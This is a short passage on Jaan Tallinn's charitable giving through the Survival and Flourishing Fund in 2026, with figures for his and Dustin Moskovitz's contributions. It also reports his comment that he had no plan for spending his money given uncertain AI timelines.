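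In 2026 Tallinn gave at a similar level through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF's list for that year's round shows about $25.1 million from him, plus about $9.0 million that appears to be matching pledges. It also shows about $29.0 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Together, these amounts far exceed the $20 million to $40 million that SFF had estimated for all its 2026 rounds, according to Granted AI's copy of the application announcement. These figures cover only SFF, so they aren't comparable with the $51 million that Tallinn reported for all his giving in 2024.

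Tallinn did not announce a new multi-year pledge when the old one ended, and his LessWrong profile showed none in February 2026. A commenter asked whether he had a plan for giving away his money, given how soon he expected powerful AI. Jaan (2025) replied that he had "no plan". He said he was quite uncertain about the timing, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it would not be obvious what to spend it on.
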